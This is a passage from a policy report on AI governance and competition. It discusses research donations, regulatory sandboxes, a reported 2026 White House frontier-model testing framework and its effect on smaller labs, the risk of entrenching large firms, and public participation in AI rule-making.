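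Access to a closed model makes researchers more dependent on a company than donated computing time does. A researcher who trains a model on donated chips keeps the model, but one who studies a closed model through a company's service can't look inside it and may be unable to repeat the experiment after the company retires that version. The least risky donations produce something anyone can use. According to NSF, it is paying $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build fully open models for science. Nvidia will benefit if scientists get used to its chips, much as Meta may benefit from the British fellowship it funds, but Nvidia can't take the models back once they are public.

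It is unclear whether donations change what researchers conclude. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned industry influence over academic research, but nobody seems to have compared studies that used donated resources with similar studies that used public ones. Until someone does, NSF could reserve enough time on government computers for research that tests the donors' own products.

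### Sandboxes for small developers

A small company may have a good product but nobody who knows how the law applies to it. In a regulatory sandbox, it can try the product on a limited number of customers under relaxed rules and learn what it must change before a full launch. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one of the first sandboxes in 2016.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have or share an AI sandbox. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. If a participant follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the Act for mistakes during the trial, though it must still compensate anyone it harms.

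Sandboxes are expensive to run because officials have to work with each company individually. Von Knebel points out that some countries don't have enough staff for this. A regulator with few specialists may have to choose between helping ten small firms and examining one frontier model. Von Knebel also notes that customers in a trial take on some risk, which is harder to judge when nobody can fully explain an AI system's decisions.

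The best evidence that participants benefit comes from finance. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied companies in the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox. After entering, companies raised about 15 percent more capital than those that hadn't entered, and their chance of raising any rose by half. They were also more likely to survive. The researchers think investors found them easier to assess and expected them to have fewer problems with regulation.

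The regulator chose the participants, and it may have chosen companies that were likely to do well anyway. Because firms entered at different times, the researchers could reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Investors may also treat admission as a sign of quality. If so, part of the gain could come at the expense of equally good companies that the regulator turned away. The study covers financial start-ups. An AI sandbox could similarly help a company that sells software for screening job applicants, but it wouldn't give a small laboratory the computing power to train a frontier model.

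### Smaller laboratories and the August 2026 framework

The White House's unpublished framework for testing frontier models caused the clearest dispute about fair treatment. A person familiar with the August 2026 meeting where officials discussed the framework told Fortune that only a handful of companies attended. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller and open-source laboratories feared the framework would steer customers towards government-approved closed models.

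The framework reportedly covers only closed models, and companies that publish their models' weights weren't sure whether they could submit them. Being left out could help these companies catch up because they would face fewer obstacles, but it could hurt them if banks or hospitals decided to buy only models that the government had examined. As of August, it was too early to measure either effect.

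The review may be harder on a small company. During its 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. A large developer can move its engineers to other work, but a company with only one model might have little else for them to do.

Several smaller companies reportedly attended the meeting, and a company can release a model without taking part, so "shut out" is still slightly too strong. The complaint about secrecy is more convincing, because a laboratory that wasn't invited can't prepare for tests it hasn't seen or find out how to become a trusted partner. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That description would fit better if customers or federal agencies began to require the review.

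### Whether close partnership entrenches large firms

A developer with 5,000 employees can easily lend two engineers to a testing institute, but a start-up with 20 employees loses 5 percent of its staff if it lends one. If the government relies on companies to pay the people they lend, most of those people will come from large companies. The five developers with American testing agreements are all large, although this is partly because the institute there concentrates on the most capable models, which small companies rarely build.

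Seconded engineers might also design tests that suit their employer's systems. For example, a test could give credit for spotting and banning suspicious users. A company that runs its own chatbot could pass, but a laboratory that publishes its model for anyone to download would fail because it can't see who is using it. This may be a real risk that the test should record, but it would be unfair to ignore other protections, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

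There is little direct evidence that companies have used regulation against competitors, and few of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed it. AISI's Inspect software is public, so a small developer can test its models with the same tools the government uses.

The trust that early partners build with government may affect access more than the design of the tests does. Von Knebel cites Moody's, S&P and Fitch, which lobbied American regulators to make official recognition as a credit rating agency hard to obtain. He argues that the resulting oligopoly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Recognition was valuable because many financial rules required ratings from a recognised agency. No comparable rule forces American companies to buy AI that the government has tested, so an early partner's advantage is smaller for now. That advantage would grow quickly if federal purchasing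 rules required testing.

Governments also favour large developers when buying AI services. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* compares public spending on AI with past support for oil, coal and tobacco, and cites Pentagon contracts worth $200 million with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The comparison is loose, because a contract buys a service, which a subsidy need not do. But a large contract can make a government reluctant to punish a supplier, a protection small laboratories lack.

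#### The case for expert regulators

Officials who don't understand a technology may write broad rules to be safe, and broad rules are hardest on small firms, which have to spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over fewer sales. Experts can help officials aim the rules at the few companies that pose the greatest risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up can tell from its computing records and accounts that these duties don't apply to it.

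Such limits need regular review. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. CSET's figures imply that GPT-4 took about twice that in 2023. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers will exceed the limit with models far less advanced than the leading ones, and the EU will need people who can judge when to change it.

Evidence from privacy law suggests that rules can favour large firms without any partnership. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, found that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors soon after the EU's general data protection law took effect in 2018. The market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its competitors. The study doesn't show whether regulators with more technical experts would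 have avoided this, and no study seems to compare the AI rules of governments that borrow experts with those of governments that don't.

Partnerships probably entrench large firms more by giving them privileged information and official approval than by borrowing their engineers. Governments could deal with much of this without giving up expert help. They could publish the criteria for taking part, pay the salaries of experts from small companies, and let any developer ask for a test. Paying the salaries would cost little. Reimbursing ten start-ups $250,000 each for a year would cost $2.5 million, though a start-up that couldn't find a replacement would still struggle to spare an engineer.

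### A public say in how companies build AI

Members of the public rarely take part in these partnerships. Governments mostly hear from them through consultations, in which anyone can comment on a proposed rule. But writing a useful comment takes technical knowledge and time. Von Knebel notes that the Canada Energy Regulator pays nonprofits and individuals to study how a project might affect them and to speak at its hearings. An AI regulator could do the same for a patients' group or a trade union.

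Expert panels can have similar problems. The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members, only four of whom were ethicists. Its guidelines left out proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and one participant complained of the group's "extreme industrial weight". But the AI Act later banned several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring.

Companies have experimented with asking the public directly how AI models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. The model showed less social bias on one test than a model trained on the company's own principles and was about as capable. The experiment showed that a developer can use public opinion to train a model,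 but Anthropic chose the question, interpreted the answers and decided what to do with the model.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan wants frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency whose work the public can see and question. This would give people more influence than being consulted on rules they aren't allowed to read. But even an open agency would see most models only after developers had decided what to build, and none of the American or British partnerships gives the public a say in that decision.
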